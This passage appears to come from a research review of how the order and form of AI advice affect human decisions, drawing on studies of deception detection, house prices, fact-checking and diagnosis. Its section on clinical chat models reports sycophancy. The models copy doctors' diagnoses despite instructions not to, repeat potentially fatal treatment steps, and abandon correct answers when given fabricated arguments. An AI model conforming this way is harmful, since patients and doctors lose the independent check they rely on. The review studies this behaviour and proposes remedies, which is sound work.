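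*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) found the opposite effect in an online experiment with 597 lay people. Participants watched 20 clips from *Golden Balls*, a British television game show. In its last round, two contestants talk briefly and then secretly choose to split or steal a cash prize. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Contestants almost always say they will split, but 46 per cent steal. Participants estimated how likely each contestant was to steal.

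An algorithm trained on the contestants' faces and speech was better than people at predicting whether contestants would steal or split. It flagged four of the 20 clips as very likely to end in a steal or a split, and was right about three. One group of participants saw each flag before the clip, another saw it afterwards, and a control group saw none. The participants did not know how accurate the algorithm was.

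Flags shown before the clip significantly improved accuracy. Flags shown afterwards influenced people's estimates much less and had no significant effect on accuracy. People who saw the flags afterwards mostly reported relying on their own beliefs. They became more confident in their own ability, but did not think the algorithm was any less accurate.

The group that saw the flags afterwards did not follow a full human-first workflow. The researchers asked participants to think about their estimate after the clip, but participants did not record it until the flag was on the screen. They still discounted the flag, which fits with Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's second calorie experiment, where nobody recorded an initial estimate either.

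Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also reviewed 13 earlier studies of algorithmic advice. The advice affected decisions in all nine studies where people saw it before judging, but had little or no effect in the four where they saw it afterwards. In one of those four, restaurant inspectors who had already ranked the places they wanted to visit largely ignored an algorithm's ranking. But the two groups of studies covered different tasks and people, so something other than timing could explain the pattern.

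The timing of AI help may also affect how well teams decide. *It Depends on the Timing* studied online teams developing a new product, each with a chatbot that shared information critical to the decision. Teams that had the chatbot's help in the first half of their discussion made better decisions than those that had it in the second half. The chatbot supplied information instead of a recommendation, so this is only indirect evidence about the AI-first workflow.

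### When the better order depends on the case or the AI

*Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports two laboratory experiments in which teams made predictions. Teams that received advice early generally made better decisions because they adopted it more readily, but they also put less effort into understanding the problem together. When the algorithm was poor, this combination made their performance worse.

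Case difficulty may also matter. In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced physiatrists, doctors who specialise in rehabilitation, used both workflows to diagnose swallowing disorders from videos. Judging first improved their performance on cases of medium difficulty but could reduce it on difficult ones. The proposed reason is that contradicting a senior doctor's recorded diagnosis threatens their professional identity, so they resist the AI's advice. Doctors resisted less when they saw the AI's advice first, but then risked automation bias on simpler cases.

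If that result holds up, it is a problem for the human-first workflow, because doctors most need help with the hardest cases, where a second opinion is most likely to reveal an error. But the study had 30 participants divided across several levels of difficulty, which is too few to confirm the result.

The evidence is also inconsistent for lay people predicting outcomes for criminal defendants. Green and Chen found a very small advantage for judging first. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton ran a similar experiment in 2021 and, according to Fogliato and colleagues, detected neither anchoring nor a difference in performance between the two orders.

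### What order changes

The order of judgement can clearly change how much people agree with the AI. When they saw its output early, the veterinary radiologists agreed with it more and the *Golden Balls* viewers were more influenced by it. The INSEAD teams also adopted early advice more readily. Hussein Keke and colleagues' puzzles are an exception, which is easy to explain because many people in the early-access group never looked at the AI's answer.

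The order of judgement has a small or unresolved effect on accuracy. An order will consistently make people more accurate only if it helps them recognise which answers to accept, rather than just changing how often they agree with the AI. Yin and colleagues found that physicians got better at this when they judged first, but Fogliato and colleagues' results show no clear sign of it, and Everett and colleagues did not report the figures needed to check.

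## Does evidence without a recommendation lead to better decisions?

Changing whether the person or the AI judges first still leaves the AI's recommendation on the screen. The evidence-evaluating workflow can remove it. Two experiments published in 2024 tested whether people decide better when they see evidence without a recommendation, and only one found an improvement.

### House prices with evidence on every option

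Le and colleagues recruited 302 lay people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia through Prolific, an online research platform. Participants judged whether each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high sale price. They saw six features of each house, such as its age and location, and divided 100 points among the three price levels to show how likely they thought each was.

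People received help from a simple statistical model in one of three forms. One group of 102 saw the model's predicted price and a bar chart of the weight of evidence for and against it. Another 99 saw the same chart but not the prediction, so they did not know which price the chart was about. The remaining 101 used a drop-down menu to view a separate chart for each price, again without the prediction. The researchers chose the 12 houses so that the model was wrong on six. This high error rate favours designs in which people follow the model less.

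| Measure | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden recommendation | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

For the two groups that never saw the prediction, the reliance figures compare people's answers with the hidden one.

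Over-reliance fell by about 20 percentage points in both of those groups, which suggests that hiding the prediction was enough to reduce it. People who saw evidence on all three prices rejected fewer correct predictions than people who saw a single unlabelled chart. Those with the single chart had to work out which price it supported before they could use it, and many ignored it and relied on their own view of the house.

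Compared with the recommendation group, people with evidence on all three prices accepted on average about 1.2 fewer of the six wrong predictions and rejected about 0.4 more of the six right ones. At these rates, people chose the correct price for at most 54 per cent of houses with the recommendation, 52 per cent with the unlabelled chart and 61 per cent with all the evidence. The true figures would be lower if people sometimes rejected a wrong prediction and then chose another wrong price.

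Viewing up to three charts instead of one did not take significantly longer. Every group in the experiment had AI help, so the experiment can't show whether any of this help was better than none.

### What the Brier score measures

The Brier score averages the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. In Le and colleagues' version, the stated probability is the share of points a person gave to the price she chose, and the outcome is 1 if that price was right and 0 if it was wrong. Someone who gives "medium" 70 points scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if she is right and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if she is wrong.

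If she does this for all 12 houses and is right on half, her average is 0.29, the same as the recommendation group's. She could lower it to 0.267 by being right on about 56 per cent of houses, or by still being right on half but giving her choices 63 points instead of 70. A better Brier score can therefore reflect more correct answers, more suitable confidence or both. The reliance figures suggest that people with evidence on all three prices did get more answers right.

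All three groups' average scores were worse than 0.25, the score a person would get by always giving their choice 50 points. So even in the best group, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

The payment rules may be partly responsible. Participants received a £2 bonus for at least nine correct answers, and an answer counted as correct if the right price had the most points. Giving that price 40 points could earn as much as giving it 100, so they had no financial reason to express doubt accurately.

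### When the evidence supports a wrong answer

People who saw evidence on all three prices, but not the model's prediction, still chose the same price as the model in more than half of the cases where it was wrong. The evidence charts came from the same model, so when its prediction was wrong, the charts usually supported the wrong price too.

Le and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment in which 95 new participants judged the same houses and explained their answers in writing. For one house, every feature supported "medium", and the evidence against "high" was strong. Everyone chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high".

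Another house had similarly balanced evidence for "low" and "medium". Several participants noticed this, and some used the house's features to decide between the two. The recommendation group saw only one predicted price and its evidence, so they had no direct way to discover that another price was almost as likely.

Evidence on every option can help people see when a model's prediction is uncertain, but it is less likely to help them spot a mistake made with high confidence. Three of the six wrong predictions were made with high confidence.

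### Income estimates with evidence on request

The unfavourable result comes from *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024). In October 2024, 375 lay people in Germany each estimated the probability that four real people earned more than the national median income. Participants saw 20 characteristics of each person, including age, education and whether they worked part-time. The AI was a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, and was right about 15 of the 20 people in the experiment's pool of cases.

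One group had no AI. A second saw only the AI's probability, such as 73 per cent, a third saw evidence for and against a high income, and a fourth saw both. The evaluative AI group had the same evidence but had to click one button to see the points in favour and another to see those against.

| Group | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate | Workload (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 | 0.26 |
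| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 | 0.28 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 | 0.29 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 | 0.27 |
| Evaluative AI | 91 | 0.230 | 52 | 0.28 |
| AI alone | n/a | 0.178 | n/a | n/a |

The evaluative AI group had the worst average score, but performance did not differ significantly between the groups in the overall test. This doesn't show that the groups performed equally well. The gap between the evaluative AI and recommendation-only groups is about three times its standard error, which would normally suggest a real difference. But it is the largest of the ten possible gaps between pairs of groups, so it may be larger than any true effect.

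In the evaluative AI group, 57 of the 91 people opened both sets of evidence for all four estimates. Most people who opened both did so within a few seconds, so the clicks don't show that they formed a hypothesis and then tested it.

Participants' workload ratings on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire, did not differ significantly between groups. Yet people without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 personal characteristics when describing how they made their estimates, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative AI group. Kornowicz suggests that people were handing over some of their thinking to the AI. If so, the evidence did not have the effect Miller hoped for, which was to keep people reasoning about the case.

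### Why the two results might differ

The experiments had different designs, and several of the differences could have affected the results.

| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per person | 12 houses | Four people |
| Features shown | Six | 20 |
| Possible answers | Low, medium or high price | Above or below median income |
| AI accuracy | 6 of 12 right | 15 of 20 right |
| Recommendation | A price, without a confidence figure | A probability |
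| Evidence | Bar charts, with the one for "low" open at the start | Bar charts and text, hidden until requested |
| Bonus | £2 for nine or more correct answers | Up to £6, depending on the Brier score |
| Group without AI | No | Yes |

The form of the recommendation may matter most. People who see only "low" don't know whether the AI is 40 or 95 per cent sure, so evidence on the other prices helps them judge its uncertainty. Some of the benefit that Le and colleagues found might therefore have come from revealing the model's uncertainty, which they could also have done by displaying a single percentage.

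Evidence can also be more useful when there are more than two possible answers. Someone choosing among three prices can compare the evidence for each, but with only two answers the evidence reduces to a single score.

Evidence that people must request can't help those who never open it. In Kornowicz's experiment, people who saw the evidence immediately scored better on average than those who had to click for it (0.185 compared with 0.230, where lower is better). After a pretest showed that people struggled to understand bar charts like those in the house-price experiment, Kornowicz added written explanations, so poorly understood charts are a less likely reason for the disappointing result.

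Kornowicz paid larger bonuses for better probability estimates, while Le and colleagues paid bonuses only for correct choices. A display that reveals uncertainty might improve people's estimates more when they have no financial incentive to make them accurate.

People had little to gain from the income model. Those working without AI scored 0.200 and the model scored 0.178, and about 44 per cent of the unaided group did better than the model. The house-price experiment doesn't allow the same comparison.

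The experiment could also easily have missed a modest benefit. Kornowicz chose a sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, larger than the one Le and colleagues found, and each person made only four estimates, so individual scores varied more. But missing a modest benefit would not explain why the evaluative AI group had the worst average.

The results conflict less if we compare only evidence alone and evidence with a recommendation. People who saw evidence alone did better on average in both experiments, although the difference in Kornowicz's experiment could be due to chance. The best group in that experiment saw a probability with no evidence, a design that Le and colleagues did not test.

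### Better judgement or a different threshold

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used a measure that separates how well people distinguish cases from how readily they give one answer over the other. The experiment assigned lay people in the UK to five conditions, and 290 remained after exclusions. Participants judged whether a theme was present and identified the words that supported their answer. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with a way to explore other interpretations. The fifth group explored evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation.

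The two measures come from signal detection theory:

sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. Suppose one doctor identifies 80 per cent of melanomas and wrongly suspects 20 per cent of harmless moles, while another identifies 69 per cent and wrongly suspects 12 per cent. Both have a sensitivity of about 1.7, so they are about equally good at telling melanomas from harmless moles. The first doctor's criterion is 0 and the second's is about 0.34, which means the second needs stronger evidence before she suspects cancer.

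The title summarises the outcome as the same performance with a hidden bias. An interface can change which errors people make without making them better at telling cases apart.

### Evidence from outside the model

The charts in the house-price and income experiments showed how a model had weighed the features of a case. Evidence from an independent source can be correct even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by asking Prolific workers to check sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model.

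An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. It was right on 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences, while individual raters without help were right on 75.1 per cent. The researchers tested different forms of assistance on 280 sentences with the AI's lowest confidence scores. The AI was right on 60.5 per cent of these.

Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, received no help or saw different parts of the AI's output. Those who saw only the search results and quotations were right on 73.3 per cent of the 280 sentences, significantly more than raters without help. They scored 79.3 per cent when the AI's verdict, which they did not see, was right, compared with 71.3 per cent for unaided raters, and 64.0 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 61.5 per cent. The last difference could be due to chance, but there was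 no sign that the evidence misled people.

When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to about 85 per cent when the AI was right, but fell significantly below that of unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall, they did no better than unaided raters.

Showing the verdict alone did not significantly increase over-reliance, but showing it with a confidence score did. Hiding the recommendation may therefore matter less than leaving out material that makes it more persuasive. However, the verdict alone did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

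One group saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Like the evidence-evaluating workflow, this format gives a case for each answer, but it did not help when the AI was right or cause harm when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored it because it contained twice as much text as any other format.

With practice, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent in a later round. By then, quotations no longer helped on the sentences where the AI was least confident, and the full output, including the verdict and confidence score, made raters less accurate on them. A design that helps beginners may therefore offer little to people who already do the task well.

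The researchers also tested a division of labour in which the AI classified the sentences where its confidence was high, and a majority vote of raters who saw quotations decided the rest. This combination was 91.3 per cent accurate, compared with 89.3 per cent when the raters had no help and 87.7 per cent for the AI alone. Some of the raters who saw quotations had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may account for part of the two-point gain.

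### Evidence alongside a recommendation

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied how 208 lay people use evidence when they also receive a recommendation. Each participant saw eight factual claims, each with a language model's verdict, the model's stated certainty and buttons that opened two source documents. The verdict was wrong on half the claims. Some participants also received a written explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty.

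Only three people opened no documents, and 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim. This is close to the 63 per cent of Kornowicz's evaluative AI group who opened all their evidence. Of the people without a written explanation, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those with one. An explanation may have given some people enough information to decide without checking the sources.

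Participants chose to use the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong, so they could tell good verdicts from bad ones to some extent, with or without an explanation. But the alternative was to "do more research", not to give a different answer. Every group saw the verdict and could open the documents, so the experiment can't show what would happen without a recommendation or how much the documents helped.

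Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the most useful addition to a recommendation depended on the task. In one experiment, 100 university students tried to identify the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. The AI was right on six of ten puzzles. Students without AI solved 24.6 per cent, and those who saw its answer solved between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent. Adding an explanation, a heatmap or probabilities for every option made no significant difference.

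Another 80 students answered questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was again right on six of ten. Those who saw only its answer scored 48.5 per cent, while those who also read an explanation by a language model scored 72.5 per cent. The explanation raised students' agreement with the AI's correct answers from 62.5 to 89.2 per cent, and the share of its wrong answers that they corrected from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent.

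That result is evidence against the idea that better reliance requires hiding the recommendation. A student can check an argument about a passage against the passage itself, which may be easier than translating a verbal explanation into a visual pattern. But Cohen and colleagues used different AI models and explanations for the two tasks, so they could not isolate the reason. Each group had only 20 students, and even with explanations, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

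In an earlier experiment in the same work, 27 students received the AI's help one part at a time. Their accuracy on the visual puzzles rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 per cent after they also saw an explanation or heatmap. Only the explanation or heatmap made them more confident, and it did not make their answers more accurate.

### Doctors and pilots

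*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested medical experts on time-critical decisions. A display that brought together relevant information did not significantly change their diagnostic accuracy compared with no AI, but adding a recommendation improved their decisions. The proposed explanation is that people under time pressure may look for evidence that supports what they already think, so information alone left the experts' first ideas unchallenged, whereas a conflicting recommendation is harder to overlook.

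This is a serious objection to relying on evidence alone, but the experiment tested only one way of presenting the information. Miller's design would show the expert evidence against her own diagnosis, which might challenge her more than a general summary does.

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared two kinds of support for professional pilots deciding where to divert a flight. One centred on recommendations, while the other, called continuous support, helped pilots develop their own view of the situation. Pilots with recommendation-centred support thought less about matters beyond the system's limits, and so over-relied on it more.

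Continuous support encouraged pilots to reason forward, starting from the situation and working towards an option, rather than backward, starting from a proposed option and checking it. But they tended to lose this benefit and return to backward reasoning when an abnormal situation arose, which is when good judgement matters most.

Recommendations were still useful, but only once a pilot had formed a preference. They could then confirm it, or challenge it and prompt further thought. As with the medical experts, a conflicting answer seems to add something that neutral information doesn't. This favours a mixed design in which the person examines the evidence, forms a view and then sees the recommendation.

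### Experiments without a stated hypothesis

Miller proposed that the tool respond to a hypothesis the person has chosen, and the experiments tested only part of this proposal. Le and colleagues let people select a price from a menu, but never asked which price they thought was right before showing the evidence. The menu opened on "low", so people saw evidence about that price first, whatever they believed.

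Kornowicz's participants could choose when to open the evidence but did not have to state a view first. Jain and colleagues just displayed search results and quotations. These studies compare ways of presenting information, so they can't show whether an AI helps by critiquing an idea the person has already formed.

Stating a hypothesis might make contrary evidence more useful to people, as Rudolph's research on trainee anaesthetists suggests, or it might make them defend their first answer.

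The participants and stakes also differed from those Miller had in mind. Kornowicz limited the task to four estimates and offered a larger bonus to imitate infrequent, important decisions, but the average bonus was only £1.79. The participants were lay people estimating strangers' incomes, without the expertise or responsibility of a doctor deciding whether to remove a mole.

### Why over-reliance falls more reliably than accuracy rises

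The claim that evidence without a recommendation reduces over-reliance has better support than the claim that it improves accuracy. Reducing over-reliance is also easier, because people who don't see the AI's answer will match it less often, including when it is wrong. Someone who guessed at random among three house prices would match only a third of the wrong predictions, an over-reliance rate of 33 per cent, but she would also reject two-thirds of the correct ones.

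Evidence improves accuracy only if it helps people correct wrong answers without abandoning too many right ones. Le and colleagues found signs of such an improvement when people saw evidence on all three prices, and Jain and colleagues found one among less practised raters who were given quotations. Kornowicz's participants and the medical experts showed no significant improvement over people without AI. A doctor who isn't shown a mistaken "naevus, 78 per cent" is less likely to make the same mistake, but she still needs evidence good enough to lead her to melanoma.

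## Does the AI stay independent after it has seen the person's view?

The human-first workflow keeps the doctor's answer independent of the AI's. It also relies on the AI's answer being independent of hers, which older software guaranteed. The classifiers in the mammography and chest X-ray studies compute their output from the image alone, so a radiologist's provisional judgement cannot affect it. A chat model such as GPT-4 generates its reply from all the text in the conversation, including the doctor's opinion if she types "I think this is a naevus" under her description of the mole.

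Language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, which is called sycophancy. Everett and colleagues link it to a training method that rewards the replies human raters prefer, because raters may favour agreement and flattery. A doctor who judges first and then shows her answer to a chat model may therefore get her own opinion back, which she would take as confirmation although it adds no information.

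### Overlap in the physician trial

The AI in Everett and colleagues' trial received the human-first group's initial answers along with each case, but its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering them. The researcher who ran the sessions noticed that the AI seemed not to follow these instructions, so the team examined 58 cases, 29 from each group. They counted how often all of a physician's initial answers appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis.

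| All of the physician's answers appeared | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Three diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| Next steps | 24% | 52% |

For diagnoses, that is 1 case out of 29 compared with 14.

Another possible explanation is that only the AI-first group had read the AI's analysis before giving their diagnoses. Everett and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the AI's output from both groups with initial answers from the human-first group alone. The comparison still used a small sample from only two of the trial's six written cases, and it relied on GPT-4o to judge which answers matched.

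Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran a stronger test with data from the same trial. For each of 92 sets of answers that physicians had submitted, they ran GPT-4o on the case 20 times with the answers and 20 times without them. Both conditions were compared against the same physician's answers, so differences between physicians can't explain the result. In the 67 sets that the researchers classed as sound, the share of AI lists containing at least three of the physician's diagnoses was 8.3 per cent without the answers and 79.4 per cent with them.

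In the other 25 sets, the physician had left out the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis in 96 per cent of its lists when it worked alone, but in only 61 per cent when it had the physician's answers. Nearly all of this fall came from one case, where the rate dropped from 90 to 2 per cent, so copying almost eliminated the correction that a second opinion should provide. In three of the other four cases, the rate stayed at 100 per cent.

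### Good and bad input across 21 model settings

Lopez and colleagues' main experiment used 61 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba in 21 configurations, some of which did more reasoning before answering. Each configuration analysed every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

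- **Alone:** the model received only the case.
- **Expert input:** it also received a list of possible diagnoses that included the correct one, with sensible next steps.
- **Flawed input:** it received the same list without the correct diagnosis, and with next steps that an inexperienced clinician might propose. For a patient with pernicious anaemia, these included high-dose steroids and discharge with iron tablets.

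The instructions again told the model not to mimic the clinician. The table shows how often the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in the AI's list, for six of the 21 configurations.

| Model | Alone | Expert input | Flawed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 92% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 87% | 27% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75% | 96% | 65% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 83% | 97% | 81% |
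| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended thinking | 70% | 90% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 79% | 88% | 79% |

Across all 21 configurations, expert input raised the rate by 20.4 percentage points on average, and flawed input lowered it by 5.4. The gain was significant in every configuration, and the loss was significant in 14.

The gain is less valuable than it looks because the expert's list already contained the correct diagnosis. A model could score better by copying from the list, which would tell the doctor nothing new. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate copying from better reasoning. Expert input also made every configuration more likely to rank the correct diagnosis first, which could help a doctor who had thought of it but was unsure which diagnosis to favour.

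The loss, by contrast, falls on the doctors who most need help. GPT-4o alone would have supplied the missing diagnosis 57 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent after receiving the flawed list. The true loss could be larger, because the models may have seen some of the published cases in training, which would make them more likely to keep the correct diagnosis. No doctor read the AI's output in these simulations, so the results don't show how many final decisions would have changed.

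The models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians rated 246 of the flawed next steps by the harm they could do. On average, the models repeated 58 per cent of the mildly harmful steps and 32 per cent of the potentially fatal ones at least once in 20 runs. GPT-4o repeated 78 per cent of the potentially fatal ones. These figures count a step even if it appeared in only one run, so the rate for a single run would be lower.

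### When the doctor argues with the AI

A chat model can also change its answer after the doctor disagrees with it. Lopez and colleagues asked each model for its most likely diagnosis, then presented a clinician's argument against it. The argument supported the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong and a plausible wrong one if it was right.

GPT-4o changed its answer in every case where the clinician was right, but also in 97 per cent of cases where the clinician was wrong. GPT-5 without reasoning switched in 86 per cent of cases where the clinician was right and 46 per cent where the clinician was wrong. With reasoning, it switched in about 6 or 7 per cent of cases where the clinician was wrong, but accepted little more than a quarter of the valid corrections. A model that rejects nearly all arguments, good or bad, is more independent, but a doctor who has spotted its mistake will struggle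 to correct it.

A clinician's reasons can sway an AI more than the clinician's professional authority. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 308 multiple-choice medical questions. GPT-4o changed 1.2 per cent of its correct answers when an unidentified clinician gave a wrong answer without reasons, and 31.2 per cent when the wrong answer included a plausible but fabricated justification. Adding professional authority to the answer without reasons raised the rate only to 3.8 per cent. The effect depends on the model, however. Lopez and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned correct diagnoses more often when the clinician gave no reasons (74 per cent) than when the clinician gave reasons (43 per cent).

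Newer models still sometimes adopt a person's mistaken view. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with patients who pressed a mistaken belief over three turns. The models changed their leading diagnosis to match the patient's belief in 23.2 per cent of cases overall, and in 32.1 per cent when the belief was close to the correct diagnosis. A doctor's opinion might have a larger or smaller effect than a patient's.

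### Asking for evidence on one hypothesis

Evidence-evaluating tools face a related risk if a language model writes the evidence. EvaSkan calculates its scores from the photograph, so choosing melanoma changes which scores the doctor sees but not their values. A chat model instead writes a new answer to each question, and the question "What supports melanoma?" already suggests a conclusion. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) defines confirmation bias in language models as a systematic tendency to amplify a prompt's framing, even when that framing is misleading.

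Zhu and colleagues produced the fabricated justifications by telling GPT-4o that a wrong option was correct and asking it to explain why. They did this for all four wrong options on every question, and the resulting text overturned 31 per cent of the same model's correct answers. A doctor testing a mistaken hypothesis could receive equally plausible support for it. But a neutral request for evidence on both sides is less leading than telling the model which answer is correct, so the 31 per cent figure does not estimate how often an evidence-evaluating tool would mislead a doctor.

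*Failing to Falsify* (2026) distinguishes bias in interpreting evidence from bias in selecting it. A model might describe a mole's slightly uneven edge as ragged because the doctor asked about melanoma. It might also describe features accurately but mention only those that fit melanoma. The second bias is harder for the doctor to notice because each statement is true when she checks it against the photograph.

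*DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise their conclusions properly when new evidence conflicts with them. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Extended thinking reduced Qwen3-32B's bias score on one type of reasoning from 0.670 to 0.008. These were general reasoning tests, so they don't show that extended thinking would solve the problem in diagnosis.

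When there are only two possible diagnoses, evidence for one counts equally against the other. Software could use this to check the model's answers by asking how strongly each feature favours melanoma over naevus, then asking in a new conversation how strongly it favours naevus over melanoma. If both answers about a feature favour the diagnosis named first, at least one is wrong. Consistent answers could still both be wrong, for example if the model misread the photograph each time.

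### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to keep the doctor's view out of the model's input. The software sends the model only the case, saves its answer, and shows it after the doctor has recorded her own, so neither can influence the other's first answer. PRAIM's safety net worked much like this with an image classifier, but none of the language-model studies above tested this workflow with doctors.

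Lopez and colleagues recommend a similar "model-first" procedure for models that conform easily. The AI produces its list before the clinician enters any reasoning. If the clinician also reads the list before making her own judgment, the workflow becomes AI-first and she may anchor on the list. Saving it unread until she has made her judgment avoids this.

The person's view could still influence the AI through what they choose to tell it. A doctor who suspects a naevus might describe the mole's regular dots in her notes but leave out that it has bled. The trial did not test this because the physicians all pasted in the same prepared text. The model could also change its answer if it later compares it with the person's, so the screen should keep the original answer visible beside any synthesis.

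The table compares this remedy with others.

| Remedy | Tested with language models? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore the doctor's view | Yes, in the trial and in simulations | Substantial copying continued |
| Tell the model that the doctor is unsure | Yes, in simulations with three models | Largely restored the correct diagnoses lost to flawed input |
| Use more reasoning | Yes, in simulations | Helped GPT-5, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently |
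| Keep only next steps that appear in most of 20 runs | Yes, in simulations | Removed many harmful steps and some useful ones |
| Save the AI's answer before it receives the doctor's | Not as a workflow with doctors | Unknown effect on final decisions |
| Request evidence on every option | Not as a remedy for sycophancy | Unknown |
| Use a separate model as critic | Not in the trial or Lopez and colleagues' simulations | Unknown |

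Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident and might have made errors, and repeated the request for an independent analysis. These changes preserved the benefit of expert input, but did little to move the correct diagnosis back to first place in GPT-5's or Gemini 3 Flash's lists. They also did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal steps.

Lopez and colleagues suggest that software should prompt clinicians to flag their own uncertainty. But a doctor who is confidently wrong would not flag anything, and she is the doctor who most needs an independent answer. Software could add a statement of uncertainty to every case, although the model could not then distinguish her confident judgements from her guesses.

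Filtering by majority reduced the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32 to 5 per cent and kept 73 per cent of the helpful steps. The 32 per cent includes any step that appeared at least once in 20 runs, so the improvement over a single answer would be smaller. The filter also can't remove an error that the model copies consistently, and with GPT-4o, 30 per cent of the potentially fatal steps remained.

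If the doctor asked for evidence on every option at once, without saying which one they favoured, the AI would not have the cue that invites one-sided support. This might not help the doctor, though. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people who saw arguments for both answers were no more accurate than people without help.

A separate critic would also need to be shielded from the doctor's reasoning, since a persuasive but mistaken justification could sway it too. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* notes that models acting as judges favour answers that are longer, more confident or closer to their own output. A second copy of the same model may also make the same errors as the first. It would be worth testing a setup in which one model diagnoses from the case alone, a different model critiques the doctor's answer, and the doctor sees both outputs without their being merged.

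## Will people do the thinking that each design asks of them?

Keeping the doctor's answer separate from the AI's helps only if she then compares the two. The human-first workflow depends on her making a real attempt at the diagnosis and thinking again if the AI disagrees. The evidence-evaluating workflow depends on her reading and weighing the evidence on several diagnoses. The AI-first workflow lets her skip most of that effort. Its supporters can argue that a design gains nothing from effort people won't make, while supporters of the other two reply that doctors catch the AI's mistakes by making this effort.

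People do some of the thinking but not all of it. More than a third of the evaluative AI group in Kornowicz's study left some evidence unopened. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study found cognitive forcing more complex than AI-first help.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that over-reliance is a strategic choice rather than an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. A person who sees an AI's suggestion can solve the task herself, check the suggestion, or just accept it. She weighs the effort of each option against what she stands to gain, often without noticing. On this account, people check when checking takes little effort or mistakes have serious consequences.

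A simple formula illustrates the idea. Suppose a correct answer is worth *V* to her and the AI is right with probability *p*. If she checks, she gets the right answer with probability *q*, at a cost in effort of *c*. Checking is worthwhile when

(*q* − *p*) × *V* > *c*

If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and checking always reveals the right answer, a check is worth a fifth of *V*. If the AI improves to 98 per cent, a check is worth only a fiftieth of *V*. People therefore have less reason to check a better AI, although each remaining error does as much harm as before.

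### Mazes with a suggested exit

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five online experiments with 731 lay people in the United States. Participants decided which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

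People who saw only the suggestion over-relied on it more in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference in either, but in the hardest mazes, where finding the route unaided took the most effort, it reduced over-reliance and seemed to raise accuracy.

The researchers had also predicted a benefit on the medium mazes, and suggest that none appeared because these mazes were not hard enough. They may be right, but this explanation is difficult to test unless researchers can say in advance how hard a maze must be for the benefit to appear.

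The form of the explanation also affected over-reliance. Written directions ("left, up, right") led to more over-reliance than the highlighted path and did no better than the suggestion alone. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. But only 15 people saw that version, and each faced just three wrong suggestions.

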